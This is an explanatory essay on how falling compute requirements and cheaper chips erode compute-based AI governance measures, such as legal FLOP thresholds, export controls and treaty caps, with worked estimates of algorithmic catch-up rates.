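# How Falling Compute Costs Limit the Useful Life of AI Controls

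## Why the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling

Developers train an AI model by having computers work through a large body of examples and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For more than a decade, both the training compute needed to reach any given capability and the price of each operation have been falling.

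Both declines weaken controls that rely on compute being scarce, because they make AI capabilities cheaper to reproduce. A control here is a measure meant to keep a capability from some actors or to bring those who build it under rules. For example, a law can place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP. An export rule can keep advanced chips out of a country. A company can restrict access to its strongest model, expecting that outsiders cannot afford to build their own.

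### Training compute and capability

FLOP is a total, like the kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, so a small cluster that runs for months can deliver the same training compute as a large one that runs for days. For language models there is a standard approximation, which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied to 809 models:

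training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

More training compute has generally meant more capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular statistical relationships between the two, in language, images, speech and protein structure. In the data that Mertens and colleagues assembled, ten times the compute roughly doubles a model's odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model at 50% would move to about 69%. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models to training compute. But across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores. The rest comes from the developer, the release date and choices particular to each model, so two developers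 with equal compute can end up with quite different models.

Training compute for frontier language models has meanwhile grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. This growth can hide the decline in the compute needed for a given capability. Leading developers use more compute every year to pursue new capabilities, while repeating an old result takes less.

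### Two causes of the decline

One cause is better software, which here means both algorithms and data. The field got more capability out of each operation when it moved from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Filtering poor text out of the training data has a similar effect. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes such improvements as shifting a curve of capability against training compute to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The same shift also gives more capability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, measures software progress in both ways.

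The essay's author suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, because developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they care about. He is not sure the numbers add up, however.

Researchers often express software gains as effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If software has become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies the two in the same way and notes that doing so assumes an improvement helps small and large training runs equally.

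The other cause is rising hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66%. Computation can get cheaper even when chips get more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

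Progress of this kind comes in spurts, as buyers move to each new generation of chips. The estimate covers only purchase prices, and rents can rise for a while. The rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, was up 40% by spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In the autumn, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported a rise of 160% since January for the newer H200. The market then seems to have turned, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A capability may therefore get more expensive for people who rent chips for some months, even though the long-term trend is downward.

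Software and hardware gains multiply, because the cost of a capability is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give convenient figures from image recognition. The compute needed to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Apply both rates to a capability that costs $1 million today:

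| Years from now | FLOP needed, compared with today | FLOP per dollar, compared with today | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0× | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.4× | $281,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.0× | $79,000 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.8× | $22,000 |

After three years, better software has cut the number of operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 16, and better hardware has made each operation 2.8 times cheaper. Together they have cut the cost of that capability by a factor of 45, so it halves about every six and a half months.

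Actual prices have fallen by close to the predicted amount. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold in four years, compared with the roughly 160-fold fall predicted by multiplying the two rates. Image classification is an old and narrow task, so its rates may not hold for language models, but the two rates multiply in the same way for any task.

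Controls weaken at different rates. Cheaper chips do not change the number of operations in a training run, so only software improvements weaken a legal limit written in FLOP. An actor with a fixed dollar budget benefits from both software improvements and cheaper chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a small formal model to work out who benefits. An actor invests *i* dollars. Hardware price-performance, written as a function *f*ₕ, turns the dollars into a compute budget *b*. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, turns the budget into performance *p*. Joined together:

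*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions rise over time, so a given investment buys more performance. Performance here is a narrow measure, such as an AI system's accuracy on the task it was trained for. The model's assumption is that a practical capability appears once performance passes some level.

Falling compute costs have two effects. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it requires less investment. The performance effect is that each actor gets a better model for the same money.

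Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of actor: a large investor that develops the most advanced models, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual or academic group with little money. At first, nobody can build a model with a given capability, X. As efficiency improves, the large investor builds one first, then the smaller company can afford to, and eventually the individual or academic group can too. By then, the large investor has long since built more capable models.

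Suppose, as an invented example, that capability X costs $100 million when the leader first builds it, and a smaller company can spend $5 million. The smaller company has to wait until the cost has fallen twentyfold. If the leader still spends $100 million at that point, and the gains apply equally to large and small runs, it gets a model that would have cost $2 billion at the start. The smaller company now has X, but the leader is as far ahead as before in what its budget can buy.

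A developer can therefore keep its lead even as every particular capability spreads. People sometimes disagree about whether compute controls work because one side is thinking about the ranking of developers and the other about who can obtain a specific capability. An export rule might keep a rival behind the frontier for many years. But if the rule is meant to keep that rival from ever having a model that can find serious software vulnerabilities, the access effect works against it, even if someone else has a better model.

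A leading developer's better model may protect the public against some dangers more than others. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their advantage for defence, for instance to find security holes before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, because in biology attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model offers little protection against an inferior one.

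The model is conceptual, and its curves are not meant to show real slopes. Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence for both halves of it. At the frontier, most of the progress they measured came from greater scale, as one would expect if the largest spenders reach new capabilities first. Well below the frontier, the compute of the smallest model from a major developer to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. Their data end in March 2025 and their main analysis uses a single test, so this evidence supports the general pattern better than any particular rate.

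The largest spenders develop a capability first when it takes a lot of compute, but some capabilities take much less. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. A specialised biological tool could be dangerous even if it never took much compute to develop.

### Where the simple model breaks down

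Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that actors have only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions and find that doing so has opposing effects.

Training budgets have grown, mostly among the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, which extends these developers' lead beyond what efficiency alone would give. Unequal access to improvements extends it further. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023, and followers cannot benefit from an unpublished method until they rediscover it. Secrecy offers only limited protection, however. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within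 months, and with less training compute.

A ceiling on useful performance helps followers close the gap with leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, falling compute needs do less to improve their performance (the performance effect) but still let more developers reach the same level (the access effect).

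The weakest assumption is that people can use only the models they train themselves. A developer may publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads them avoids the cost of training, and the developer cannot take the release back. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

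Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes less compute than ordinary training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's essay describes, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% doesn't include training BERT itself, which somebody else had already done, and this is why distillation appeals to actors trying to catch up.

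Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, including any long reasoning before it answers. Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips on which most AI runs) for training but only a few to run. Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its capability without adding to its training compute, so a count of training FLOP can understate what a system can do.

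### The time that scarcity buys

Heim and Pilz define a "critical period" that begins when a large investor first develops a capability and ends when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. Governments can use that time to prepare defences, or try to lengthen it by limiting access to compute. Heim and Pilz expect the period to be short in most cases, but they do not estimate its length.

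Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. It is much less clear how soon that point could arrive. The estimates he cites for the yearly reduction in required training compute range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a capability needs one hundred times more compute than an actor has, it would come within reach after a little over four years at the lower rate and less than fourteen months at the higher one. Cheaper chips, distillation or a release of open weights could shorten those times. Anyone who proposes or relies on a control that depends on compute being scarce therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how long it will last.

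## Deciding what a control protects and when it has expired

A control expires when an actor it was meant to stop can obtain the restricted capability despite it. Estimating when this will happen requires specifying the capability, the actor and an event that others could check to confirm it.

"Keeping dangerous AI away from criminals" is too vague a goal to determine when a control has expired, since some criminals can already do some harm with AI. A more useful goal would be to prevent a criminal group with $5 million from obtaining a model that can, without an expert's help, find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used server software. The control would expire sooner against a group with $50 million, and a group that has an expert may need only a weaker model.

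The capability should be described as a task that someone can test rather than as a number of FLOP, because the compute needed for the same task falls every year.

### Five controls and what would end them

| Control | Capability at stake | Actor | Event that counts as expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compute threshold | One that lawmakers want developers to test for, such as substantial help with a biological weapon | Any developer who would otherwise have duties under the law | A developer can train a model with the capability using less compute than the threshold |
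| Chip export control | A model with a stated military or cyber use | Developers in the restricted country | They can gather enough compute from all the chips they can buy, make, rent or smuggle |
| Restricted release of a model | Whatever the model can do that public models cannot | Everyone outside the approved group | Someone outside the group can train or download a comparable model |
| Protection of weights against theft | The same, free of the developer's safeguards | A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service | The thief can copy the weights, or can get an equivalent model without stealing |
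| Treaty cap on training | One that the parties think nobody should build | Every developer | A training run below the cap can produce the capability |

Each event in the table is defined by what an actor can do, and actors can usually do something before anyone sees them do it. The first public reproduction of a capability therefore gives the latest possible expiry date, and the true date may be months earlier.

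Unlike the other four, a legal threshold places duties on those who build a model but doesn't keep anyone from building one. It expires when developers can legally build the capability without taking on those duties.

Estimating when an export control expires requires a broad count of compute, because counting only legally imported chips will put the date too late. American rules restrict chips above certain performance levels, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that enforcing these rules takes several abilities that the rules do not supply. Officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it travels through a third country, and stop restricted developers from renting equivalent computers or combining many weaker chips. A government that mainly wants to keep a rival behind the frontier needs to define expiry by a different event,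 such as the rival's best model matching the leader's.

Restricted release and protection of weights can both fail suddenly, through a leak or theft, or gradually, as outsiders become able to build an equivalent model. Compute trends can't predict a leak or theft, but falling compute costs can be used to estimate when outsiders will be able to build an equivalent, so that date should be estimated separately. For example, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview could lose its purpose without a leak if outsiders built a model that matched it.

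A treaty cap would forbid training runs above a set size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for one to pause AI development before uncontrollable capabilities emerge, but concedes that better algorithms would keep lowering the compute needed to reach them. The cap may stop being useful before it can be enforced. One enforcement proposal relies on chips that count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and four more years before enough of them are in use, for a total of at least five and a half years. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that the compute needed for a capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would by then produce what takes about 400 times as much compute today.

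### The legal thresholds and what crossing them triggers

The EU AI Act sets the lowest general compute threshold. Under Article 51 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but left this threshold unchanged, as shown in the consolidated text of 27 July reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

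American laws use a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023, along with a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, as did New York in its RAISE Act.

| Law | Line | Status | Main duties above the line |
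|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological-sequence models) | Revoked | Tell the government about training plans, security measures for the weights and the results of adversarial testing |
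| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

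Only the European duties are enforced by a regulator that can keep a model off the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The American order worked mainly through reporting. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that it did not require companies to run adversarial tests, but a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible.

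The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also allows exceptions in both directions. A provider above it can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, on grounds such as the model's data, size or number of users. So a capability that comes to need less than 10²⁵ FLOP will at first escape the automatic duties, but it may still come under the Act later if somebody notices it.

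Anyone estimating how long one of these thresholds will last should count operations as the law does. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run, because the published scaling laws describe that stage and later stages usually added about 1% to the total. Their figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning for reasoning models, so the choice of which stages to count now affects the total more.

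### Two purposes that pull a line in opposite directions

Heim and Koessler sort possible thresholds by where they fall relative to existing models. In mid-2024 the American threshold lay above every officially reported model and was meant to give the government an early look at future ones. The European threshold already covered a few frontier models, such as GPT-4.

A threshold can serve to identify the most advanced developers at any given time. The EU Act leans this way, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read that as a changing group of models, so the Commission would have to adjust the threshold as the frontier moves. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay defending thresholds, takes a similar view of early warning. Regulators would have developers test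 every model above the current generation and, if the tests found nothing dangerous, would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

A compute threshold can also mark a fixed danger, such as useful help for an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. The compute needed to provide that help falls each year, so the threshold has to fall too.

The two kinds of line separate quickly. Suppose that both start at 10²⁶ FLOP today, that frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for the danger falls threefold a year:

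| Years from now | Line that follows the frontier | Line that follows a fixed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years they differ by a factor of more than 3,000. No single number can serve both purposes for long, and if legislators leave the threshold at 10²⁶, it will soon serve neither.

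The falling column shows the fastest decline that might be necessary. Heim and Koessler note that society may get better at coping with a capability, for instance because defenders use the same models to repair software. The line could then come down more slowly, or not at all. Attackers may also become more numerous or more willing to use AI, which would be a reason not to slow or stop the decline.

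The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. If the threshold is meant to mark the point where models become dangerous, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware only lets more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, which Heim and Koessler treat as a possible reason to raise the threshold and spare smaller firms.

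Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

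### What happens on either side of a line that stays put

As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more capable models fit under a fixed threshold. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would drop below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years. At the sixtyfold yearly decline at the top of Barnett's range, it would take about seven months. The American thresholds would stop covering the capability almost at once.

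Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found the same trend among small open models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the average score of the best daily entries with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. By then, many far larger models scored below them. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

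These comparisons overstate the saving in compute, however, because a small model can require as many operations to train as a large one if it is trained on much more text. Hooker's figures show that parameter count had become a poor guide to performance, but they don't show how quickly capabilities fall below a threshold set in FLOP.

Meanwhile, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2024 only one model available in the EU had officially reported compute above it, though outside estimates put a few others above it too. By April 2025 about 30 models worldwide were over 10²⁵ FLOP and two were over 10²⁶, according to estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). A year later Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

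Kumar and Manning also forecast the totals for the end of 2028. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They set aside part of it for training released models and divided that part among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
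| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each line also rises from year to year. A line set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast, with a range from 6 to 35.

The forecasts err in both directions. They miss many less prominent models, especially well below the frontier, because they rely on a database of notable ones. They also include models that developers never offer in Europe or America, which inflates the number expected to have legal duties.

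Falling prices also increase the number of models above the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024, assuming cheap rented chips and excluding staff. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more computation each year, the same run will cost about $1.4 million in 2028. A university consortium could then face duties that lawmakers designed for the industry's richest companies. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, but this revenue test does not address capable models below the threshold.

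Dean Ball describes the resulting choice in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. If regulators keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with much less compute. If regulators leave it unchanged, much of the industry will come under oversight, at great cost and so far without much evidence of harm. Ball therefore favors abandoning compute as a trigger for regulating models, though he would accept reporting requirements at the frontier.

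### Whether training compute tracks risk

Hooker's more basic objection is that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. She also argues that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Justifying a threshold scientifically would require predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of doing so.

She also lists things that a count of training operations leaves out. Two models can have the same count even though only one has had safety training. Letting a model reason step by step, or giving it a search tool, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and most of that gain isn't reflected in the count. The laws are also unclear about how to treat a system that passes work between several models, each below the compute threshold.

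The lower US compute threshold for biological models shows how a threshold can fail to identify the dangerous models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but seemed no more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences to under half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, since these use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and their quality depends more on the data.

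Ball objects to the incentive that compute thresholds create. American banking law treats banks differently according to their capital, but banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that every developer already wants to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Training compute correlates with a model's statistical error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that a threshold should only be a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. Evaluations of those models then determine which safety measures are necessary. For the first step, a regulator needs a number that is cheap to calculate, that developers can estimate before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check without seeing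 trade secrets. Capability tests come too late for that, and developers can game them. The essay in Transformer adds that without any filter, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests on models that almost certainly don't need them.

Heim and Koessler also argue that developers have little to gain from using less compute to stay below the threshold, because with a given algorithm this produces a weaker model. Better algorithms do allow the same capability with less compute, but they consider this the natural progress of the field rather than evasion. That may be a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't affect expiry, because a capable model below the threshold escapes the automatic duties whatever its developer's motives were.

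The evidence from Mertens and colleagues partly supports both sides. Compute matters most among the highest-scoring models, so a high compute threshold is a reasonable way to find where a new capability is likely to appear first. It is a much weaker guide to what developers can do below it. The threshold should therefore work well for early warning but fail later, when the capability spreads.

A filter is useful for as long as the models worth testing are above it, and that period depends on the capability.

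The filter defence also does not apply to a treaty cap, which forbids a training run outright instead of selecting it for tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is such an imperfect proxy for risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the opposite view, because evaluations cannot find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Which is right depends largely on how far one trusts the evaluations. But a cap has no second stage to catch a mistake. If it is set too high, a dangerous run can lawfully go ahead, and algorithmic progress makes the error a little larger each year.

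## Measuring how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls in a year. At a catch-up rate of 10, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now. Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold for language models, which covers most of the published central estimates, but some of those estimates have error margins wider than the whole range. Researchers used different models, tests and stages of training, and some set out to measure something other than catch-up.

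### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things, which Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, separates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is the extra capability that leading developers get from better software, for a given growth in their compute.

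Researchers can observe catch-up fairly directly from each model's release date, test score and estimated training compute. Measuring frontier progress properly would require knowing how good a model someone could have built in 2012 with 2012 methods and today's compute. No one built such a model, so researchers extrapolate to larger sizes from families of models that share the same methods but differ in size.

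The two rates can differ widely. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability, and knows that the capability is achievable and sometimes how to achieve it. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. But if additional compute brings diminishing gains at the frontier, better software there may replace a very large amount of compute.

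How long a control lasts depends on the rate of catch-up, because the control expires when a second actor, or a fiftieth, can match the first. A frontier rate is more useful for predicting when new capabilities that might need controls will appear.

The distinction affects which models belong in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate because their low training compute depends on a larger model that somebody else trained. Scher objects that this makes little sense for catch-up, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. He is surely right when the purpose is to judge how long a control will last. Here the choice made little difference, with an estimate of about sixfold a year without distilled models and about fivefold with them. The sorting was imperfect, though, because developers often don't disclose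 whether they distilled a model.

### Fitting a line through the least-compute models

The simpler way to estimate the catch-up rate is to follow the smallest amount of compute that has been enough for a given score:

1. Choose a score on a broad test.
2. List every model that has reached it, with its release date and estimated training compute.
3. Go through the list by date and keep only the models that used less compute than all earlier ones.
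4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the number of factors of ten by which the required compute falls each year.
5. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher took his compute estimates from Epoch AI and his scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. The models he studied date from March 2023 to September 2025.

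Take the models that scored at least 20. GPT-4 was the first in the data to do so, with 21.5 in March 2023. In all, 51 models with usable compute estimates reached the threshold, and eight of them lie on the line because each used less compute than any before it. The last of the eight came out in July 2025. The fitted line falls by 0.934 factors of ten a year, and

10^0.934 ≈ 8.6

so matching GPT-4's level took about 8.6 times less compute each year. Over the 28 months from the first model to the last, that adds up to a fall of about 150-fold.

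This is one of the better-supported lines, with more models than most and over two years of data, but it is still sensitive to single models. When Scher refitted it with one frontier model removed at a time, the rate ranged from about 8 to 33. When he kept only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident", the line began in July 2024 instead of with GPT-4, and the rate rose to 40.

Other scores gave very different rates:

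| Minimum score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period of the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
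| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |

The figure of a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year comes from extending a steep drop over less than seven months to a full year, and it is not a plausible annual rate for any capability.

Scher took both the median of the slopes, which is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, which is 57-fold. For the average, he gave more weight to the scores he trusted more and none to scores of 50 and above. He rounds the result to 60, the top of Barnett's range. The average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, and without that line the same weights would give about 25-fold. The median is safer because one implausible slope can't change it much.

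Several features of the method tend to make the rate too high. It selects the model with the least compute, so models with underestimated compute are likely to end up on the line. In early versions of Scher's analysis, a few wrong database entries, including those for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, raised the rate to about 200.

The line is also too steep when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute. The field did not improve that much in a week. In his Epoch AI newsletter essay on software progress, Anson Ho gives a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹²,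 or more than 240 million, in a year.

The lines for the lowest scores probably start too late. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10 and 15 as well as 20, but only because weaker, earlier models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no compute estimate or no score. If some of them reached 5 or 10 with less compute than GPT-4, the true lines for those scores are flatter.

Even with good data, the choice of test and threshold can change the rate this approach gives by around a factor of ten, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows for computer vision. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a moderate increase in compute, so newer methods seem to save little. But early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so newer methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. An estimate for a particular control should therefore use a threshold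 as close as possible to the capability of concern.

### Fitting a statistical model to compute and time

The alternative is to choose an equation that relates compute, time and performance, fit it to many models at once, and calculate the rate from the result. This method also uses data from models that never set a record, but its accuracy depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship.

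Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. The core of their equation is

loss = A / *N*ᵅ + B / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the effective number of parameters, *D* is the effective amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the models. "Effective" means that each real parameter and each real token counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. A later model can therefore reach the same loss with fewer real parameters and tokens.

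Suppose that the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 16.8 months and the data needed does too. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it halves in half that time, every 8.4 months. That was the central result for compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The yearly factor follows from the halving time:

2^(12 / 8.4) ≈ 2.7

This is the "threefold a year" figure that much of the policy literature repeats. The published interval corresponds to about 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. Anson Ho later used updated data and gave a much wider interval, 1.5- to 64-fold.

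The figure is now dated, because its data end in 2023. The data also cover only pre-training, so they leave out everything developers do to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason. Predicting Wikipedia articles is also very different from any task that a control is likely to concern. Ho and colleagues warned against extending the trend too far. It implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute between 2014 and 2023, but they did not see a reduction even half that large in their data.

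*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Anson Ho was also the first author, uses capability in place of loss. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model, *C*, and relates that to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much capability a model gains from more compute. The term *b* stands for the quality of the model's software, because a model with a higher *b* reaches the same capability with less compute.

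The first step is to estimate *k*. The paper does this with families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so that better software cannot explain why the larger ones score higher. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average *k* was 0.168. The second step is to calculate *b* for every model and measure how fast it rises among models at the frontier of capability. It rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

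exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated rate depends on *k*, which comes from just twelve models. Using only the first Llama family, the required compute falls fivefold a year. Using only Llama 2, it falls fourfold, and using only Llama 3.1, twentyfold. The *k* for Llama 3.1 is unusually low because compute seemed to improve those models little, so the equation attributes more of the overall improvement to software. The paper treats this value as suspect but gives no strong reason to exclude it. Allowing for statistical error in each family, the estimates range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

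The same paper also reports direct line fits similar to Scher's. Their median was about tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. The paper puts these fits in an appendix and describes them as less reliable. Scher finds this odd, since the appendix uses more models than the main estimate. Neither approach has much data, but the line fits at least measure catch-up.

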